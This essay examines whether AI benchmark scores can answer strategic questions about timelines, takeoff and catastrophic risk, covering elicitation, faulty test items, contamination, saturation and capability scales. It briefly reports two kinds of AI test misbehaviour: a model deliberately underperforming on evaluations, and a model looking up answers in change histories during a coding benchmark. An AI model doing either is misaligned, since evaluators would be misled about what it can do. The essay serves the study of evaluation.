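# Whether capability benchmarks can answer strategic questions about advanced AI risk

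## Strategic questions, benchmarks and what counts as evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. It is one kind of evaluation, which is any structured test of an AI system. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers consult them when choosing one. Legislators rely on benchmarks too. Reuel (2025) points out in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators of whether a model carries systemic risk.

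People also use benchmark scores to argue about strategic questions, which are questions about the long-run course of AI on which large decisions depend. Three of them come up in most of the debate. The timelines question is when AI will reach a stated milestone, such as automating AI research. The takeoff question is what course progress will follow, and how fast, once AI does much of the work of improving AI. The catastrophic risk question is how likely it is that people misusing AI, or AI acting against human intent, will cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control.

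Some of the people who run capability tests do so to assess catastrophic risk. METR is a research organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026) quotes its stated mission, which is to develop scientific methods to assess catastrophic risks from such abilities. Whether a test score can help answer a question about catastrophic risk depends on what links the score to the risk.

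### What goes into a score

In one task from MirrorCode, a programming benchmark that METR developed with the research institute Epoch AI, an AI system must rebuild an existing program that converts Markdown text into web pages. The system receives the program's documentation and a working copy that it can run on any input, but no source code. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original, which has about 16,000 lines of code. AI systems can already do this task. Tom Adamczewski, who did most of the engineering on MirrorCode, guesses in Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks, though he calls the guess "extremely speculative".

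A result like that depends on the tasks, the scoring rule, the test set-up and the comparison with humans. The tasks are always a small sample of a larger domain. GPQA, a science benchmark, consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and anyone who uses it to draw conclusions about science in general is relying on those questions.

Adamczewski sorts scoring rules by who or what judges the output. A program can check it mechanically, as in MirrorCode. A language model can mark it against a detailed rubric, as in APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in corporate law, consulting and investment banking. Or people can judge it, as in the Remote Labor Index, where graders look at real projects from a freelancing platform and decide whether the AI's version would have satisfied the customer. Mechanical checking is cheap and exact, but it restricts the benchmark to tasks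 whose results a program can check, which excludes much of what people do for a living.

A benchmark's set-up includes the tools, instructions and computing budget. In the 2024 ARC Prize, a contest built on visual puzzles, entries limited to about $10 of computing and those allowed about $10,000 both reached roughly 55%. CeSIA's *Benchmarks*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, concludes that a score means little without its budget, since one system may beat another just by spending more.

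A comparison with human performance turns a benchmark percentage into a phrase like "expert level", and the quality of these comparisons varies a great deal. GPQA tested specialists on questions from each other's fields and found that physicists do poorly on the chemistry questions, whereas MirrorCode's human comparison is one engineer's guess.

Older benchmarks also specified the training data, which testers no longer control. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes the classic design as a defined prediction problem, a standard dataset that the organisers split into training and test portions, a metric and a public leaderboard. Everyone trained on the same data. Language models train on large parts of the internet, so a tester usually cannot tell how much of the test was in a model's training data.

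### The chain from a score to a probability of catastrophe

Freiesleben and Zezulka put the logic of using a score into one line:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, I is the inference someone wants to draw, and A is the set of assumptions that make the inference valid. More ambitious inferences need more assumptions, but even the most modest one, from the score on these questions to the expected score on further questions of the same kind, requires that the test questions be independent of the models, that they be independent draws from one population, and that there be enough of them.

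Reuel uses GPQA to show how widely readers' conclusions from a single score can vary. Anthropic reported a score of 87% for Claude Opus 4.5 under the label "graduate-level reasoning". One reader might conclude that the model reasons at graduate level, another that it can write a research paper, and a third that it can help with high-school homework. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) state in *Measurement to Meaning* that a claim needs more evidence the wider the conceptual gap between it and what the test measured. For example, success on mathematical olympiad problems is decent evidence that a system can solve textbook problems in linear algebra, but weak evidence that it has human-expert-level mathematical reasoning.

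Strategic questions are much further removed from a benchmark score than either of those claims. Estimating overall risk from a score requires successive claims about an ability, a trend, a date, an effect in the world and a harm. The table sets out these steps for MirrorCode.

| Link | What the argument asserts | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Score to ability | AI can build large programs to an exact specification | The tasks resemble other work of that kind, and the system did not memorise the originals |
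| Ability to trend | Each generation of systems manages bigger programs | The measure keeps its meaning from one generation to the next |
| Trend to date | AI will manage the largest software projects by a certain year | The trend continues, and someone can say which point on it matters |
| Date to effect in the world | AI companies hand over their programming, and research speeds up | Exactly specified programming is a large part of the work, and no other bottleneck eats up the gain |
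| Effect to harm | A person or an AI system uses such abilities to cause a catastrophe | Someone has the motive and the access, or the system has the tendency, and defences fail |
| Harm to overall risk | Catastrophe has a certain probability, all causes together | The estimate also covers the routes that nobody has tested |

A claim about timelines depends only on the links up to the date. A claim about takeoff also depends on the link to effects in the world, specifically effects on AI research, and a claim about catastrophic risk depends on every link. Some links are also less certain than others. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean tasks and messy real work (the fourth row) among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AI that matches human abilities.

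The argument from a benchmark score to catastrophe has six links, and that length alone weakens it. If each link holds with 80% probability given the ones before it, which is generous for several of them, the whole chain holds with a probability of about 26%. The score therefore fails to establish that catastrophe is likely, though there may be other grounds for believing so.

### The likelihood ratio

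The likelihood ratio gives a way to say how much a result should count, and it works for every link. It is the number of times more probable a result is if a hypothesis is true than if the hypothesis is false. Multiply the odds one gave the hypothesis beforehand by this ratio, and the product is the odds one should give it afterwards:

odds after = odds before × P(result if true) / P(result if false)

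Someone who puts 20% on the hypothesis that AI will automate AI research within five years gives it odds of 1 to 4. If a benchmark result is three times as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, the odds become 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. If the result is only 1.1 times as likely, the odds become 1.1 to 4 and the probability rises to about 22%. Even a perfect score leaves the estimate at 20% if it was equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true, because the update depends on this ratio and not on the score itself.

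This matters because people in 2026 expect high scores. Benchmarks now tend to saturate within months of their release, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Suppose a new benchmark has a 95% chance of saturating within a year if the five-year hypothesis is true and a 90% chance if it is false. Saturation then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 and raises the 20% estimate to 21%. Failure to saturate would change the estimate more, cutting it to 11%, because its ratio is one half (5% against 10%).

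Several good scores can provide little more evidence than one. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, observes in Epoch's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) that scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, even across fields. Two independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the 20% estimate to 69%. But if the first score already made the second predictable, the second adds almost nothing and the estimate stays near 43%.

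The same arithmetic shows how evidence weakens along the chain. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of getting a certain score if it has some dangerous ability, and a 20% chance if it does not. Suppose also that the ability has a 60% chance of existing in worlds heading for catastrophe and a 50% chance in other worlds, and that the score bears on catastrophe only through the ability. The chance of seeing the score is then 44% in the first kind of world (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) and 40% in the second (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2). The score is strong evidence of the ability, with a likelihood ratio of 3, but weak evidence of catastrophe, with a ratio of 1.1, even if the test was done correctly.

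All these figures are invented, and the method's weakness in practice is that people have no record of past takeoffs from which to calculate the ratios. They must estimate them, and may do so badly. Adamczewski gives himself as an example. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer questions like GPQA's, he would have predicted far larger effects on the economy and society than had appeared when models scored around 50%, so he would have given the result too high a ratio. Burnham, however, thinks the scores did signal something big, if not its exact shape or date, and cites the enormous investment in AI and the growth in revenue from paying users. He does grant that people expect more of benchmarks than they should.

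### How much to ask of benchmarks

Burnham's August 2026 post on the nine big questions makes the ambitious case for benchmarks. The first three questions are economic. The first is whether AI can do a whole job, rather than the well-defined pieces of one that people mostly give it today. His favourite test is a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. The second is whether AI is improving in the areas likely to produce the next large economic effect, such as hacking, operating a computer, or talking a technician through the repair of a factory machine. The third is how consistently the best developers lead the rest across different fields, which partly determines whether the leaders can earn enough to pay for their data centres.

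The other six are about what drives AI ability:

- why scores on different benchmarks rise together, whether because companies work on every field separately or because of some common factor like IQ in humans;
- whether AI can do AI research and development, some versions of which lead to runaway growth in capabilities;
- whether a system can learn on the fly from repeated attempts, in which case tests before release would not show the limits of what it can do;
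- how much a system gains from thinking longer, where experiments so far tend to show logarithmic gains at best;
- how well reinforcement learning, which is training by reward for success, carries over to tasks unlike those in the training;
- whether AI can come up with new ideas.

The question about AI research concerns takeoff, and several of the others would help with timelines. None of the nine is about how probable a catastrophe is. Burnham mentions hacking as a likely area of impact, and dangerous tasks in the question about learning on the fly, but answers to all nine would still not establish who wants to do harm, what stands in their way or what AI systems tend to do without instructions. Burnham also says that benchmarks can help answer the question about competition between developers, though probably not settle it, and that the most consequential AI research happens inside companies,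 where outsiders cannot see it.

*From benchmark to threat model using capability trajectories* is bolder than other work on the hopeful side. It treats a benchmark as a measurable surrogate for an ability that can't be observed directly, and uses it for a strategic purpose. Its example is SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. It says an agent that could resolve 90% of real software problems at expert level could, in principle, improve itself by gradual steps. Using a benchmark as a surrogate is reasonable, but the paper moves from a score to self-improvement in one sentence, which assumes that the benchmark's problems stand for real ones and that software is what holds AI research back.

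The opposite view is that scores support rankings and claims about minimum capability, and little more. There is good evidence that they support rankings. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes an experiment with ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark central to the advances of the 2010s. Researchers built a second dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web images and made it as unlike ImageNet as they could in everything except size. When they retrained the main model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, by contrast, do not carry over even between similar datasets. Rankings are therefore the most reliable result a benchmark provides, but they cannot show whether progress has sped up because they don't measure the size of the gaps between models. Rankings have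 also become less reliable for language models, because adding a few weak models to a benchmark that pools many tasks can reverse the order of the top ones.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish the minimum a system can do, but not the maximum, and that they cannot reliably predict what its successors will do. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls many benchmarks "largely useless" because it finds so little evidence of their construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures.

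That verdict goes too far because, as Salaudeen and colleagues argue, a test that fails to measure reasoning may still support a narrower claim. Burnham, despite his optimism, reads GPQA this way. In his view, a model that does well on it will also do well on other self-contained, graduate-level science questions, but the benchmark could never show how much that would help a working scientist.

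## What a score shows about a system's abilities

The first step is to infer an ability from a score, and this inference is much stronger when a system succeeds than when it fails. A system that solves a task by its own work can do that task, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been tested with poor elicitation. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, computing budget and tuning to draw out a model's best performance.

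In CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of hacking skills, GPT-4 Turbo had a 5% success rate at exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. Researchers on Project Naptime then tested the same model in a new harness, the software that gives a model its task, carries out its commands and stores its notes. It exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt, and all of them when it had several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart cite the case as evidence that a low score cannot show what a model is unable to do.

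### Lower and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, say that a success proves a system has an ability. Testing therefore gives a lower bound on what the system can do. The bound covers the tasks in the test and others like them, but real attacks do not come from a standard question set, and a system may do much better in real use than under test conditions. A single success also does not show that the system can do a task reliably, since one success in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate as low as 0.1%.

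They argue that testing cannot put an upper bound on a system's abilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out everything the system can do. A system that fails a test may pass it with more training, a better harness or a new way of using the model. A system that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might even pick up the missing skills while working on it.

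Some arithmetic shows how little a run of failures rules out. Suppose a system makes 50 independent attempts at a task and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^50. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 6%. Where attempts are cheap this is little comfort, since someone who tries 100 times at a task with a 3% success rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Pushing the bound down to 1% takes 299 failures in a row. And the formula only covers the set-up that the testers used. No number of extra runs in the old CyberSecEval harness would have revealed the 71%.

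Epoch AI ran into the same limit when it tried to estimate how many problems in FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, the models of the time could solve at all. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that 32 runs of GPT-5 produced only one solution that no other run had already found, which looks like a ceiling. But ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison with a web search tool, solved 14 problems that nothing else had solved, so a system with one extra tool got past the plateau that repeated runs had reached.

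Two episodes from 2026 suggest that released models can have abilities that nobody has drawn out. In the first, OpenAI announced that an unnamed internal model had disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports that a mathematician then got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. Later, OpenAI's unreleased GPT-6 Astra solved ten open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi relays reports that two older models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable, could then prove one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Both episodes are imperfect tests, because anyone who repeats a success already knows which problem is worth trying.

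The best reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that hardly anyone needs an absolute upper bound. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the people who might misuse it will get more out of it than its testers did. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing could answer this in principle. Testers can use versions without safety training and can train a model for the dangerous task. Outsiders can do neither unless the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public or stolen. But Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that actual testing fell well short of this standard, and they doubted that testers could get as much out of a model as a state could.

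Developers can also add a safety margin. If better elicitation tends to triple scores, a developer can act as soon as a score reaches a third of the dangerous level. But the right margin is hard to choose. A factor of three would have been far too small for GPT-4 Turbo, whose score rose fourteenfold. Still, an upper bound is usable if it specifies an attacker, a budget and an expiry date. For example, testers can support a claim that amateurs with a few thousand dollars will not get a closed model to do a particular task in the next six months. The sceptical argument is right about upper bounds without these conditions.

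Barnett and Thiergart also argue that tests of today's models can't reliably forecast what later ones will be able to do. Company safety frameworks assume that a milder precursor ability will appear early enough for a scheduled test to catch it before the dangerous one emerges. But the gap between the two may be shorter than the interval between tests, or one improvement may produce both at once. A large jump in 2026 supports this worry. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the same standard harness. Part of the surprise came from weak elicitation, though, since Sol did far better on the public games once OpenAI changed two settings. Better elicitation would therefore give better warning of later abilities, as well as a better upper bound on what current models can do. The argument also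 concerns specific abilities, and an average over many tests may be easier to forecast.

Their case is strongest for AI systems that act on their own against human intent. Testers can't rely on drawing out more of the system's abilities than an attacker could, because the attacker is the system itself, and it may use its abilities better than any tester can. It might also underperform on tests on purpose. Training the system on examples of good performance can counter this, but only for tasks where humans have such examples, so it doesn't work for abilities beyond the human level.

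### Faulty test items

All of this assumes that the test marks answers correctly. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming, consists of 500 bug reports and requests from real open-source projects. A model changes the code to resolve each one and earns the point if the result passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems they examined, all of which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. Some hidden tests required a particular implementation. One imports a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so many correct solutions fail. Other tests checked for features that were missing from the description.

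About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are faulty. A programmer who worked from the descriptions alone would struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so progress in AI may have appeared to slow because few fair problems were left to solve.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated review with a final human check counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers counted 249. An outside programmer's audit of the whole set, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% were unsolvable. OpenAI's count also includes tasks whose tests are so lax that incomplete solutions pass, so the estimates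 are closer than they look.

Faulty tasks can therefore raise or lower a score. The best models reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, although only 66% to 73% of its tasks were sound by OpenAI's two counts. A model with that score must have gained at least 8 to 14 points on broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Lax tests account for some of these points. The automated review found lax tests in 4.1% of tasks, and the engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4%. The rest of the points must have come from lucky guesses about hidden requirements or from knowing the answers.

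Professional mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath, and other experts reviewed each one before release. Epoch AI first estimated, from a second review of a random sample, that 1 problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June correction repaired 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42%. Experts had missed most of these errors, and AI found many of them once it was good enough at the mathematics. If this is typical, the hardest current benchmarks contain errors that nobody will notice until models can nearly solve them.

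### Training on test material and looking up answers

Faulty items mostly make models look less capable than they are. Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, makes them look more capable. It also undermines the use of a score as a lower bound on ability, because a correct answer recalled from memory does not show that the model can solve a problem it hasn't seen.

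OpenAI tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each SWE-bench Verified task over 15 turns, in which it could change its approach. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden test required but the description did not, and the software version that had introduced it. These results show that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points they gained from it.

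A model with the right tools can also look up the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Hyrax (2026), a blog reporting second-hand, describes an experiment by the coding-tool company Cursor in which Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix from the change history or the web in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

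The score fell less than the 63% suggests. Retrieved fixes made up about 55 points of the original score, so the score would have dropped to around 32% if the model had been unable to do any of those tasks itself. Most of the time, the model seems to have looked up a fix it could have worked out or remembered from training. The original score overstated the model's ability by about 14 points, which is a large error for ranking models but a modest one for a claim that the model can program.

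Testers can check for contamination by keeping some problems secret from the developer. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, including 28 of the 48 that Epoch AI used for scoring the original Tier 4, the hardest level. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the problems OpenAI could see with its scores on the secret ones. On Tier 4, the model solved 25% of the visible problems and 55% of the secret ones, the opposite of what cheating would produce. On the easier tiers it did better on the visible problems, 52% against 42%. Neither difference was statistically significant. With only 20 secret problems at Tier 4, the comparison could rule out massive leakage but would miss a small effect.

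### The harness and construct validity

On the day GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. In each of the test's games, an AI system has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and win in few moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the lower score came from its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The higher score came from a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, as OpenAI's own products do.

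OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the case for these features in July. The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game afresh at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in settings that favour its models, but the ARC Prize results for Astra support OpenAI's case.

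The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort setting did. In the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the setting. In the second harness, it scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best Standard result. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's launch coverage, like much of the press, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without saying that the two scores came from different harnesses. The like-for-like comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%.

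Astra's two scores serve different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions. The higher score is the right lower bound on what Astra can do, since the system did solve those games. ARC Prize now publishes both. It also tried a third harness in which Astra could write and run its own code. It treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such help.

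The gap also raises a question of construct validity. If the Standard score measured only how well a system learns an unfamiliar game, better memory should not have added 37 points. The score must also have reflected Astra's skill in deciding which notes to keep. ARC Prize can answer that it wants to measure this skill too, because it expects a future artificial general intelligence to manage under those conditions. That choice is reasonable, but it changes what a low score means, and readers who concluded from Sol's 7.8% that it could barely learn new games were wrong.

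Weak construct validity is common. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 critical studies from the previous decade and lists it among the recurring problems. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) identifies 57 ways a benchmark can mislead the people who rely on it, and rates all 26 benchmarks it examined as carrying a significant risk of doing so. The second paper's findings are expert judgements, and its own reviewers agreed on them only moderately.

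Companies add to the problem when they present their results. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Different developers described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities. The most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning drew mostly on science and mathematics, and the papers behind many of them said little about construct validity and presented the results as signs of progress towards artificial general intelligence. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, so readers could not use most of them to compare rival companies.

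### How benchmarks saturate

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks to find out which of them saturate and why. They took the gap between the best score and the fifth-best, divided it by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio R, and computed an index:

S = exp(−R²)

The saturation index is close to 1 when the top five models are too close to tell apart and close to 0 when they are clearly separated. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation (0.7 or above), including 14 at 0.9 or above.

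Age and test size predicted saturation best. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, although that trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less likely to saturate. Keeping the questions private had no visible effect on saturation, but only 8 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less likely to saturate than multiple-choice ones. Expert-written benchmarks seemed to take longer to saturate than crowdsourced ones, but the crowdsourced ones were also older.

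The result on test size comes partly from the formula. Akhtar and colleagues calculate uncertainty from the square root of the number of questions rather than the number itself. If the best model on a benchmark scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 85%, the index is 0.77 (high saturation) with 500 questions but 0.44 (moderate) with 5,000. An ordinary significance test would find a difference between those two models even with 500 questions. The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which the top models all do equally badly can count as saturated. The figure of 29 is therefore best read as the number of benchmarks whose top scores are close together, whatever the reason.

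FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems, saturated faster than almost anyone expected. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* put GPT-5 Pro at 13%. GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 19% to 31% in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and Epoch AI then measured 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on the corrected set, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

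The correction makes the last step look bigger than it was. Epoch AI had repaired or removed 19 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems. If no model could earn a point on those 19, the 18 problems that GPT-5.4 Pro solved came from about 30 sound ones, and its success rate on sound problems was nearer 60% than 38%. Going from 60% to 98% in a few months is still very fast.

### What a saturated benchmark still shows

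A benchmark can saturate because systems have mastered its tasks, or because it is too small or too faulty to register the differences that remain. For Tier 4, mastery is the better explanation, because scores approached 100% on a corrected set and Epoch AI found no sign that the secret problems had leaked when it checked an earlier model. The scores therefore support the claim that AI can, at a minimum, solve research-level problems that take specialists days or weeks, provided that each has a definite answer a computer can check.

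This does not show that AI can do everything research mathematicians do. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems $300 of computing per conjecture. Astra resolved two of them (3%), and the other four systems resolved none. Proofs must be written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step, so the marking does not rely on an answer key that could be wrong. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* acknowledges that errors may remain in the Lean versions of the problem statements, 18 of which an AI system wrote.

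A score on a fixed list of problems also includes the failures, which announcements of solved problems leave out. When OpenAI published Astra's ten results, one of its researchers acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. The 3% is a lower bound, since a larger budget or a better harness might raise it.

A saturated benchmark remains useful for testing smaller and cheaper models, and for checking that a new version has not lost an old ability. A second measure, such as cost or number of moves, is sometimes still informative after the score has reached its limit. Astra scored 98% or more at five of the six effort settings in the more generous harness, but the cost across the six ranged from about $17,000 to $23,000. ARC Prize could also still count moves, and Astra needed fewer than the median human player on 96% of levels. But the score can no longer show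 how far the best systems exceed the level the benchmark tests, or how much better the next system is.

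## Putting scores on a scale and measuring the speed of progress

Tracking progress over several years requires combining many tests into one scale, because benchmarks saturate and most older systems would score near zero on a benchmark hard enough for today's. Two such scales dominate the debate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, gives each model a single score fitted statistically from many benchmarks. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

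Both scales rank models well, but they are much less reliable as evidence of how fast AI is improving or whether progress has sped up.

### How many scores become one

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. They assume that each AI model has a single overall capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

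score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in capability takes a model from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) gives an example that is simplest with a slope of 1. A model that scores 27% has a capability one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. A model that scores 50% is at that difficulty, and one that scores 88% is two units above it. Going from 27% to 50% is therefore a gain of one unit, and going from 27% to 88% is a gain of three. If the slope were 2, the same changes in score would be gains half as large.

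The capabilities, difficulties and slopes all have to be estimated from benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and computed the values that best reproduce those scores. This method can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them.

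The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI publishes the index (ECI) on a different scale, where GPT-5 scores 150. The ratio of two models' ECI scores therefore doesn't show how many times more capable one is than the other. Only differences between scores can have quantitative meaning. On the WinoGrande-based scale, the best models gained about 0.55 a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

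A single number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explains 71% of the variation on average. But it doesn't account for specialisation. For example, Claude models do better than it predicts on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that suits numbers varying by multiples. For the rest it relies on estimates or on times from its own quality checks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

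P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and the slope β are fitted to the agent's results. When a task's length is h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% probability of success, where β(log h − log t) is about 1.39. For example, with base-2 logarithms and a slope of 0.7, log h − log t is about 2 at that point, so the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon.

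This is almost the same equation as the ECI's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch AI infers it from the AI scores themselves. METR's result is therefore in hours, a familiar unit.

People often misread the time horizon. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the horizon is not how long an AI can work on its own. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

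*How to game the METR plot* suggests that the exponential growth in time horizons may come from the logistic curve used to calculate them. It recovers the trend from each model's overall accuracy, without information about which tasks the model solved. A METR employee replied in the comments that quite different curves also produce exponential growth. The employee attributed the growth to METR's tasks being spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of their length and to a roughly steady rise in the share of tasks that models solve. Another reader replaced the curve with local averages and got a similar trend, with somewhat wider margins of error.

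The reply settles the question about the curve, but it also shows that the time horizon is close to an ordinary benchmark score in different units. Lewis estimates that each gain of six percentage points on METR's tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. The same progress can therefore look steady on a chart of scores and explosive on a chart of time horizons.

### Why speed needs an interval scale

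Rankings alone can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, because that requires comparing the sizes of gains. Such comparisons need an interval scale, on which equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. Temperature in Celsius is an example, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30.

Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but we wouldn't say they are 50% better. He borrows a comparison from Lizka Vaintrob, likening a score to a reflection in a funhouse mirror, which stretches some parts of the body and squeezes others but keeps them in the same order. A benchmark's designers can cause this distortion unintentionally. If they include many tasks of about the same difficulty, a small improvement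 at that level will look like a large one.

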